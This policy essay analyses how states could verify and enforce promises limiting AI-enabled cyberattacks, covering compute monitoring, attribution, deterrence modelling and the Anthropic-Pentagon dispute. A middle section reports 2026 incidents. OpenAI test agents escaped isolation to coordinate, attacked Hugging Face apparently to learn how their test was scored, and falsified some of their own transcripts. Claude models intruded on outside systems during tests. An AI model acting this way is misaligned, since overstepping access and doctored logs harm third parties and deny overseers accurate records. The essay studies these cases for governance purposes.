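Suppose a country's AI agents search the software that runs hospital equipment for flaws. Until the agents find a flaw, their work is the same whether the country plans to repair it or exploit it, so even an inspector who saw every line of code they examined couldn't tell which the country intended.

The inspector could ask later whether Northland had told the software's maker about the flaws. Disclosure would be some evidence of good faith, but Northland could report 95 of 100 flaws and keep the five most useful, and the inspector could not detect this without a complete record of the search.

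States could avoid this problem by banning models that are good at finding flaws, but the ban would also hurt defenders. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, described below, the programmer Simon Willison argued that unequal access to strong models was already making software harder to secure. AI companies also routinely remove a model's usual safeguards to measure what it can do, so finding a model without them wouldn't prove bad intentions.

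### What each tool could show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors must check that a state's declared uses of AI follow the rules, by confirming that the state produced its models as it claims and that the models have the required properties. They must also check that there are no large undeclared uses, by accounting for everything that known data centres do and looking for hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips.

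Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to verify compliance. They argue that each could work alone if states developed it fully, and that several together would catch more cheating. The last column of the table shows whether each method could also reveal what someone used the AI for, which matters most for the promises considered here.

| Method | What it could show | Main weakness | Could it reveal the purpose? |
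|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which models, code and data the chips ran | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that a rival may not trust | Perhaps, if the records include what the model received and produced |
| Taps on data moving between chips | Whether the chips did the work their owner declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Perhaps, with the same records |
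| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work adds up to all the computing at a site | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know and will report | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Yes |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Some people lie well | Yes |
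| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Yes |

All this applies only to large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. That includes training the most advanced models, but it would not include a small team running an existing model on a few servers to break into a ministry.

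Chips are the easiest part of AI to track because so few companies can make the best ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines needed to print cutting-edge chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them. If inspectors know how many chips a country has, each chip they find in permitted use leaves one fewer that could be used to break the rule.

But even a small error can leave a lot of computing power unaccounted for. Suppose Northland has a million AI chips and inspectors account for 99 percent of them. The missing 10,000 would be less than a tenth of the number planned for the Batam campus in Indonesia, but enough for a project as large as those Baker and colleagues want to monitor. If Northland also had a secret chip factory, the total of one million would be too low.

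Data centres are probably still hard to hide. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think states can currently see a good deal of each other's AI projects because the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change. Harack and colleagues plan for that possibility by assuming a developer could spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to watch small sites too.

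**Monitoring large computations.** MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets rules based on the quantity of computation. It would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Inspectors would find chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and visits to suspicious sites.

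After finding the chips, inspectors would first determine whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. This distinction makes sense for a treaty against superintelligence, since the draft lets people keep using today's models. But it would do little to enforce a ban on cyberattacks, because an agent attacking a Southland power station would be running on an existing model, and its use of computing power could look ordinary.

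Researchers know that the amount of computing used is an imperfect measure of how dangerous an AI system is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that states might ideally restrict dangerous AI by requiring international approval of the evidence that a system is safe. It proposes limits on computing because AI safety is not yet well enough understood for that. MIRI, which published the paper, also wants inspectors to find out what finished models can do. That would be more informative than counting operations, but it would not show whether a model will be used for attack or defence, because a model that can break into a bank can also test the bank's defences.

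The more ambitious proposals would let Southland check what Northland's chips had done without learning Northland's secrets. They rely on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters calculated from a file. The string doesn't reveal the file's contents, but it lets the owner prove later that the file hasn't changed.

In the scheme Harack and colleagues describe, Northland's data centre would produce commitments for the models, code and data it used. Northland would later send the actual files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and inspected. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the commitments, run Southland's tests on them and release only the results. Southland could also keep its tests secret so Northland could not prepare for them.

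*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that such tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. In principle, they could even reveal purpose. If Northland's records included everything its agents were told and did, a test could search those records for attacks on hospitals.

Those records would be difficult to get. Northland would have to send the work of its own military hackers through a system that Southland had helped design, and it might refuse even if the system protected its secrets perfectly. Northland could also agree, then run its attacks on a few servers outside the system. Harack and colleagues expect this problem to be worst for weapons. They judge that states can't verify rules for data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They rate the prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons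 as "very limited" today and "limited" after those five years.

**Guarantees built into hardware.** A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee would put a second processor in the same sealed device as an AI chip, where it could certify what the chip had done and block it from doing certain things in future. In *Part III* of their study of these devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider using them to guarantee other countries' sovereignty as well as to enforce safety rules.

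Southland would have to trust that the device had no secret weakness. One solution is to put two guarantee processors in every device, one made by each side, and have the device shut down if their outputs disagreed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of devices. If they tested one device in 1,000 and Northland had tampered with 1,000 devices, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them. With 5,000 bad devices the chance would be over 99%, but with ten it would be only 1%.

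Random testing is therefore good at catching a fraud large enough to train a forbidden model but poor at catching a small one. Aarne and Petrie warn that compromising a single device might be enough to steal a powerful model. They also expect small amounts of unregistered computing to escape the system, which they consider tolerable because they worry mainly about the most powerful models. But a cyberattack might need only a small amount of computing.

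Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could grow "relatively quickly" but don't estimate how long it would take. Harack and colleagues expect new features inside AI chips to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. Separate devices added to existing equipment might take as little as several months of focused work. Those months seem to be the best case for the devices alone, since Harack and colleagues also say that full verification would need at least a year of preparation and perhaps a few. Baker and colleagues add that developers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies.

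States could start with whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work, because these need no new chips. They are also the best way to discover intent. An official who was in the room can reveal who ordered an attack, which a power meter can't do. For example, a defector described the Soviet biological weapons programme to Britain.

These methods are unreliable, though. Northland could staff a secret project with a few very loyal people and keep them away from inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that need special rules for hardware, and it lists ways to evade methods in each group. A combination would be harder to evade, but the methods that best reveal purpose would still depend on people disclosing what they know.

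### Finding out who attacked

Southland could know everything about Northland's data centres and still not know who had broken into its own power grid. Attribution usually begins with technical evidence, such as the attackers' code, the servers they used and the hours they worked. But attackers can route attacks through hijacked computers in other countries, borrow another group's tools or plant false clues. The code that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained signs pointing to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

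Intelligence can connect a group of hackers to a government. For example, an intercepted message might show an officer giving the order. But a state that publishes the message may reveal how it was intercepted, and the other side will then close that channel. Harack and colleagues note that this "disclosure dilemma" can make knowledge of a violation politically useless.

The last step is a political judgement. Leaders must decide how sure they need to be, whether to make a public accusation and whether they are willing to damage relations with the accused. They might privately warn an ally about something for which they would publicly accuse a rival.

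Publicly attributing a cyberattack can take months. The United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures in less than four weeks. Western governments took about eleven weeks to blame Russia for the attack on the satellite company Viasat at the start of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The White House took about seven months to accuse North Korea over WannaCry in 2017, and Britain and the United States took nearly eight to accuse Russia over NotPetya, another destructive attack that year. Governments may have known earlier than they said. These cases are also among the successes, because each ended in a public accusation.

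If a promise covers only AI-enabled attacks, the victim must also show that the attacker used AI. Speed and volume can be good clues, but they would not reveal a human hacker who used a model to write part of the code. The company that runs the model may have the best evidence. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude for an espionage campaign. The security blog mbgsec (2025) criticized the company for sharing no technical data that would let others investigate, and questioned why Chinese hackers would choose an American model when they had plenty of Chinese ones.

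Beijing could ask that question too, although it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong. And a hacker who downloads an open model and runs it privately leaves no record with any AI company.

### Intrusions that no government ordered

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack the platform, and no government was involved.

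The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know which model was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face thus correctly identified the kind of attacker within days, but the public learned whose models were responsible from OpenAI's own admission on 21 July.

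Both companies are based in the United States. If the same agents had broken into a company in Southland during a military crisis, Southland's government might have spent those ten days believing that Northland had attacked. Hundreds of agents working together would have looked a lot like a planned operation.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company then searched its own records and found more cases, in which its models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one case the effects reached 15 outside systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing its findings, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

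Anthropic had not noticed the incidents either, although it had the transcripts. It found the first three in late July, and the earliest of those dated from April. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, from January, which Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test runs had missed. Anthropic found it in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A foreign inspector would be unlikely to get that much access, and could easily miss an intrusion that the developer had overlooked for seven months.

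Even good records may not show what an AI system was trying to do. In July, Anthropic thought that AI models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and it regretted making such strong claims about their beliefs based on what they wrote. The models had not tried to hide their actions, and intent would be even harder to determine in a case of deliberate deception.

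METR found that the OpenAI agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. Some of the agents had made one command look like another. This is a serious problem for verification schemes that rely on an agent's own logs. A cryptographic commitment can prove that nobody changed a log afterwards, but not that the log was accurate to begin with. Inspectors would need a separate record from equipment that the agents could not reach.

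A government can also be more directly involved in an accident than it was in these cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident from its own testing on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Britain ran the test but did not order those actions.

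Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is generally responsible for what its own agencies do, even when they exceed their instructions. It is usually responsible for a private company's conduct only if it directed or controlled that conduct. A victim could therefore make a stronger legal case against a government if its own agency had run a test than if a private company had. Lawyers might still argue over whether an AI agent's unplanned action counts as the agency's conduct.

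After 2026, "it was a test that went wrong" is a believable explanation for an intrusion. That should make governments slower to assume an intrusion was deliberate, but it also gives attackers an excuse. If Northland gave this explanation over an incident hotline, it could back up the claim by letting outside investigators see the transcripts, as OpenAI did with METR. But the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and had to rely heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

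### From most to least checkable

The best-developed verification tools would suit a limit on building powerful AI, but none of the promises considered here includes such a limit. The ranking below is based on how likely other states are to learn of a breach while they can still respond. It is a judgement, and the differences between the middle places are small.

1. Not forcing third states to choose a side. Midland knows when Northland has threatened to cut off its chips, and export rules and trade agreements are often public. Midland might be too frightened to complain, and Northland might call its threat an ordinary commercial condition. But nobody would have to trace an anonymous attacker or inspect a data centre.

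2. Not attacking critical infrastructure, in a rival's territory or a third state's. People notice when the lights go out. The victim must still rule out an ordinary fault and find out who was responsible, which may take months. Code that Northland has hidden in a power grid for later use is much harder to detect. A ban that covers all attacks is easier to check than one limited to AI, because the victim doesn't have to prove how the attacker worked.

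3. Not attacking nuclear command systems. Armed forces watch these systems closely, so Southland would probably notice a serious disruption. It would be reluctant to show anyone the evidence, because that could expose how the systems work. It would also struggle to tell preparation for an attack from spying.

4. Not using third states' infrastructure. Midland can question the company that runs its data centre, and can order an inspection without Northland's consent. But Northland could rent servers through a front company, use them for a few hours and leave. Midland might never have a reason to look.

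5. Not conducting any hostile cyber operations. This promise covers so much that somebody would probably discover a breach sooner or later. A year without discoveries would prove very little, however, because states can prepare cyber weapons in secret and victims overlook many intrusions.

6. Requiring a human decision before an attack. Southland sees the attack, not the meeting at which an officer approved it. An attack looks much the same whether or not anyone did. Northland could commit cryptographically to its approval records and reveal them later, but this would not show that the officer had understood the plan, or that Northland had recorded every attack.

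7. Not using AI to dominate other states. Inspectors could check whether Northland's known models refuse to help with conquest, but not whether a secret model would. They can't inspect the intentions of a future government at all, which is the problem Patell and Guest identify. An actual attempt at domination would be the most visible breach on this list, but by then Southland might be unable to respond.

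## Whether the rule could be enforced

Suppose Southland has good evidence that Northland's AI agents cut off the power in a Southland city, breaking a promise not to attack critical infrastructure. No police force can make a great power stop, so Southland and its friends must decide whether to punish Northland themselves and what losses they will accept to do it.

Governments have usually done little in response to cyber incidents. James Lewis, in the RUSI commentary, says the main problem for cyber norms is a lack of accountability. If Soviet tanks had crossed into Western Europe during the Cold War, the West would have responded quickly and with force, but only a handful of cyber incidents have drawn a similar response. Lewis thinks that the 2015 promise on commercial theft collapsed within months, sooner than FireEye's figures suggest, and that the United States did not object when the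 theft resumed. The United States and China also disagreed about what they had promised. China argued that national security justified stealing purely commercial technology to build up its industry.

### Accusations, charges and sanctions

The easiest response is a public accusation. It warns other victims and may embarrass the attacker, but a government that denies everything loses little. In August 2025, agencies from thirteen countries jointly linked three Chinese companies to the Salt Typhoon hackers. China routinely denies such accusations.

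Criminal charges can identify individual hackers and detail what they are accused of doing. In March 2025 the United States charged twelve Chinese nationals, including two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, with years of hacking. People who face such charges usually stay in their own country and are never tried, but they risk arrest if they travel. That July, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accuse Xu of stealing COVID-19 research for China's Ministry of State Security. The risk of arrest probably worries hackers more than the ministry, which can hire people who are willing to stay in China.

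Sanctions freeze a target's assets and forbid others to deal with it. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned one of the companies behind Salt Typhoon. Fifteen months later, Sutton told Congress that the group was still hard to remove. Sanctioning a small contractor hardly hurts China, and sanctions on something China values could hurt the United States too. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the US government had halted plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon because it wanted to protect a trade truce.

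North Korea already faced some of the heaviest sanctions in the world when its hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The FBI publicly blamed them within a week. Neither the sanctions nor the prospect of quick attribution prevented the theft. Sanctions may have encouraged it by closing off other ways to earn foreign money.

This record gives Northland little reason to expect a severe penalty for anything short of a disaster, but it doesn't prove that punishment is useless. Nobody can count the attacks that governments decided against, and Chinese commercial theft fell around 2015, when Washington was combining criminal charges with a threat of sanctions. Salt Typhoon is also mainly a spying campaign, which governments tolerate more than they would a blackout.

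### Hitting back within the law

International law lets a victim go further than sanctions. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state may respond to an unlawful act with a countermeasure, a step that would normally be unlawful. Southland might disable the servers from which Northland was attacking. It could not use force, violate basic human rights or do disproportionate harm, and it would have to stop once Northland complied and made amends. Except in urgent cases, it would have to tell Northland first and offer to negotiate. If Southland blamed the wrong country, its response would be illegal.

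A countermeasure is lawful only if the other state broke international law, and breaking a political promise is not enough by itself. A blackout would probably violate Southland's sovereignty anyway, but no existing rule clearly requires a human to approve each cyberattack. The two countries would need to put the promise of human approval in a treaty for Southland to be able to take countermeasures over a breach of it. Without a treaty, Southland could respond to that breach only with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats.

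Midland may be too weak to retaliate alone, and governments disagree about whether its friends are allowed to take countermeasures for it. Estonia said in 2019 that they are, while France said the same year that they are not. The UN talks haven't settled such questions, and RUSI notes that a proposal for a new norm on countermeasures failed there.

Southland could also stop keeping its own promise. If the promise is in a treaty, a serious breach by one party generally allows the other to suspend it. The United States did this in 2019 with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned. Southland could do this without a court or allies, but it would give up the protection it wanted. The threat of doing so also has moral and legal limits, since an attack on Southland's hospitals would not justify an attack on Northland's.

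The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto either. Lewis still wants states to refer more cyber cases to the Council, because it is the only body whose decisions UN members must carry out. A veto at least exposes the government that casts it, and since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after each one. The Council might therefore embarrass Northland, but it could realistically punish only a country that has neither a veto nor a powerful protector.

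Lewis finds a more encouraging precedent in the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement to limit missile exports. Its members shared intelligence to watch for violations, and they seldom broke the rules because they agreed that the spread of missiles was dangerous. Northland and Southland would have much less in common than those members did, since each would be giving up attacks on the other.

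### When keeping the promise pays

Northland's best reason to keep its promise may be that it wants Southland to keep abstaining too. A repeated game can show when this reason is strong enough. The numbers are illustrative:

- If both countries abstain, each gets 3 in every round.
- If Northland cheats in secret, it gets x in every round until Southland detects it.
- After detection, both countries go back to attacking each other and get 1 in every round for good.
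- Northland values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now. This 0.9 is its discount factor.

A payoff of 1 in every round is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. Abstaining forever is worth three times as much, or 30.

Let p be the chance that Southland detects cheating in any given round, and V the total value of cheating. Northland gets x now. In the next round it faces either the punishment, worth 10, or the same situation as before, worth V:

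V = x + 0.9 × [10p + (1 − p)V]

Collecting the terms with V gives:

V = (x + 9p) / (0.1 + 0.9p)

Northland does at least as well by abstaining if V is no more than 30. Multiplying both sides by the denominator turns this condition into x + 9p ≤ 3 + 27p, and therefore:

p ≥ (x − 3) / 18

If cheating gives Northland 5, a detection chance of about 11% is enough to deter it. If cheating gives it 20, Southland needs a chance of about 94%. Above 21, even certain detection doesn't deter Northland, because it gains more in the single round before the punishment starts than it loses afterwards. The last column of the table shows the results if Southland responds more mildly, leaving both countries with 2 per round instead of 1.

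| What cheating pays per round | Detection chance needed if punishment leaves 1 | Detection chance needed if punishment leaves 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 22% |
| 10 | 39% | 78% |
| 20 | 94% | No chance is enough |
| 25 | No chance is enough | No chance is enough |

"Detection" has to include noticing an attack, identifying the attacker and being willing to act. Suppose Southland notices half of Northland's attacks, identifies Northland in 60% of those cases and is willing to act in 40% of the cases it identifies. The overall chance of detection is then 12%, just enough to deter Northland from cheating for a gain of 5. If Southland is willing to act in only 30% of the identified cases, the chance falls to 9% and Northland cheats. Better forensics would therefore achieve little if leaders kept putting trade first.

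Some restraint in cyberspace looks enforceable on these terms. Attacking hospitals in peacetime might be worth 3.5 to the attacker, hardly more than abstaining, so a detection chance of about 3% would be enough to deter it. A promise to give up all hostile operations is harder to enforce, because useful attacks are worth more and victims fail to detect many of them.

The pledge against domination also fails for a different reason. The prize could be far above 21, but Patell and Guest warn that Southland may also be unable to impose the punishment. If domination gave Northland 10 in every round permanently, it would be worth 100, compared with 30 for abstaining, and a defeated Southland could not reduce that. Any enforcement has to work before Southland is defeated, perhaps through a deposit that Northland would lose or the threat of sabotage.

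The model assumes that Southland will punish Northland forever, although both would gain by making peace. If Northland expects Southland to forgive it after a few rounds, it has more reason to cheat. The model also keeps x, the payoff from cheating, fixed, but better AI could raise it every year, and a promise that held when x was 5 might fail when x reached 20. Leaders may also be less patient than the model assumes. With a discount factor of 0.5, detection would have to be certain to deter cheating even when x is 5.

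The model also leaves out false alarms, a risk that is hard to dismiss after the intrusions by AI agents in 2026. If Southland had a 5% chance in each round of mistaking an accident for cheating and ending the agreement, the value of honest abstention would fall from 30 to about 24. A milder or shorter punishment would reduce the harm from mistakes, but it would also deter cheating less.

### Leaving the agreement

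Northland could lawfully withdraw from the agreement instead of cheating. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied how such withdrawals might work in a treaty that limits the computing power used to train AI. Finke assumes that such a treaty would bind great powers mainly because breaking it would damage their reputations. Making the treaty easy to leave would weaken even that constraint, because a lawful withdrawal would probably damage a state's reputation less than a breach.

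Several arms treaties let a state leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. In practice, each state decides this for itself. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing threats from terrorists and "rogue" states. North Korea said in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many other members still don't recognise its withdrawal.

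Requiring members to give notice before withdrawing gives the remaining members time to react. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and its battleship Yamato did not enter service until December 1941. An AI lead could grow much faster than a naval one. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods longer than four months.

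Finke chose a notice period of four months to suit members that want to leave. In this scenario, a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to catch up, and the members need to be free in time to stay ahead of it. If Southland's main fear is Northland itself, it would want a longer period, because four months might be enough for it to build one data centre but not to secure its power grid. But if the period is very long, a government in a hurry might just stop complying. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, without formally withdrawing.

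A limit on training would bar Northland from training larger models until its notice period ended, but the pledge against domination would let it build AI as powerful as it liked and give notice only when ready to use it. Southland would then have four months to choose between submitting and launching the preventive attack that the pledge was meant to make unnecessary. A government that intended to dominate others might not give notice at all.

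Better drafting could make the cyber promises harder to abandon. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, and a state that is in an armed conflict when the notice ends stays bound until the conflict is over. A similar clause would bar Northland from dropping its promise on nuclear command systems just as a war began. However, no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, so it is weak evidence of what great powers would accept.

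Negotiators could also leave out a withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't leave a treaty without one unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to it. Finke would leave the clause out of an AI treaty if no outsider had a realistic chance of building the most advanced systems. But governments change, and a new one may resent its predecessor's promises. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it and given notice of withdrawal again.

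### Companies that could refuse

A government that wanted to break its promise would probably need help from private companies. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged technology companies to become a neutral "digital Switzerland". In April 2018, 34 companies, including Microsoft, Facebook and Cisco, launched the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising not to help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises. Many more companies have joined since.

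The accord's promise covers only "innocent" targets. A company could still help Northland attack Southland's army, and perhaps an arms factory if the company decided that the factory was not innocent. The accord has no inspectors or penalties, and Google, Amazon and Apple were not among its founding members.

Governments have been reluctant to discuss this subject with companies. RUSI describes a 2013 dinner that a large American technology company hosted for the UN's cyber negotiators. The host asked whether any of the negotiators wanted to speak, and none did.

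A company can enforce a limit most easily when it runs the service itself. Microsoft could cut off the Israeli intelligence unit because the unit was using Microsoft's cloud. A company has much less power once it has delivered a model to a government's own systems, and it may suffer serious consequences if it tries to restrict its home government. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates both problems.

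### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

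On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop the limits on its services. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might expose military systems to sabotage or spying. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. The formal designation followed in early March, under two laws.

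The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Another senior official said the company had expected the Pentagon to call it for permission in real time before making an exception to one of its limits. The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic could disable or alter a model during a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

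Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help the department switch to another supplier. The company told the court that it can't see what the military asks Claude to do, and can't change or shut down a model after delivering it. The government did not rebut this evidence.

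Courts have reached opposite conclusions under the two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, and noted that a Pentagon official had told the company "we are very close here" the day after the formal decision to designate it. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* that the government planned to appeal.

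On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions on regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

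On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take it, because that court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

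Whoever wins the dispute, Anthropic's limits would not have enforced a ban on cyberattacks, because the company's terms allowed them. Its limit on autonomous weapons is closer to a human-control rule, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not see whether the military was complying. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many of them had never raised such concerns.

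Refusals by companies might also restrain only one side. RUSI notes that some governments have complete control over their private companies, and a company there could hardly turn down its own military. If the appeals ruling stands, an American company that sets similar limits will risk losing far more than one contract. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

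The Pentagon's demand that companies allow "all lawful uses" of their AI suggests a more promising way for them to help enforce the rule. If Congress banned AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, they would no longer be lawful, and a company could refuse to help with them without claiming a veto over military policy. Its staff would also have a stronger case for reporting what they saw. A president's public vow would not have the same effect, because an operation can break a vow and still be lawful.
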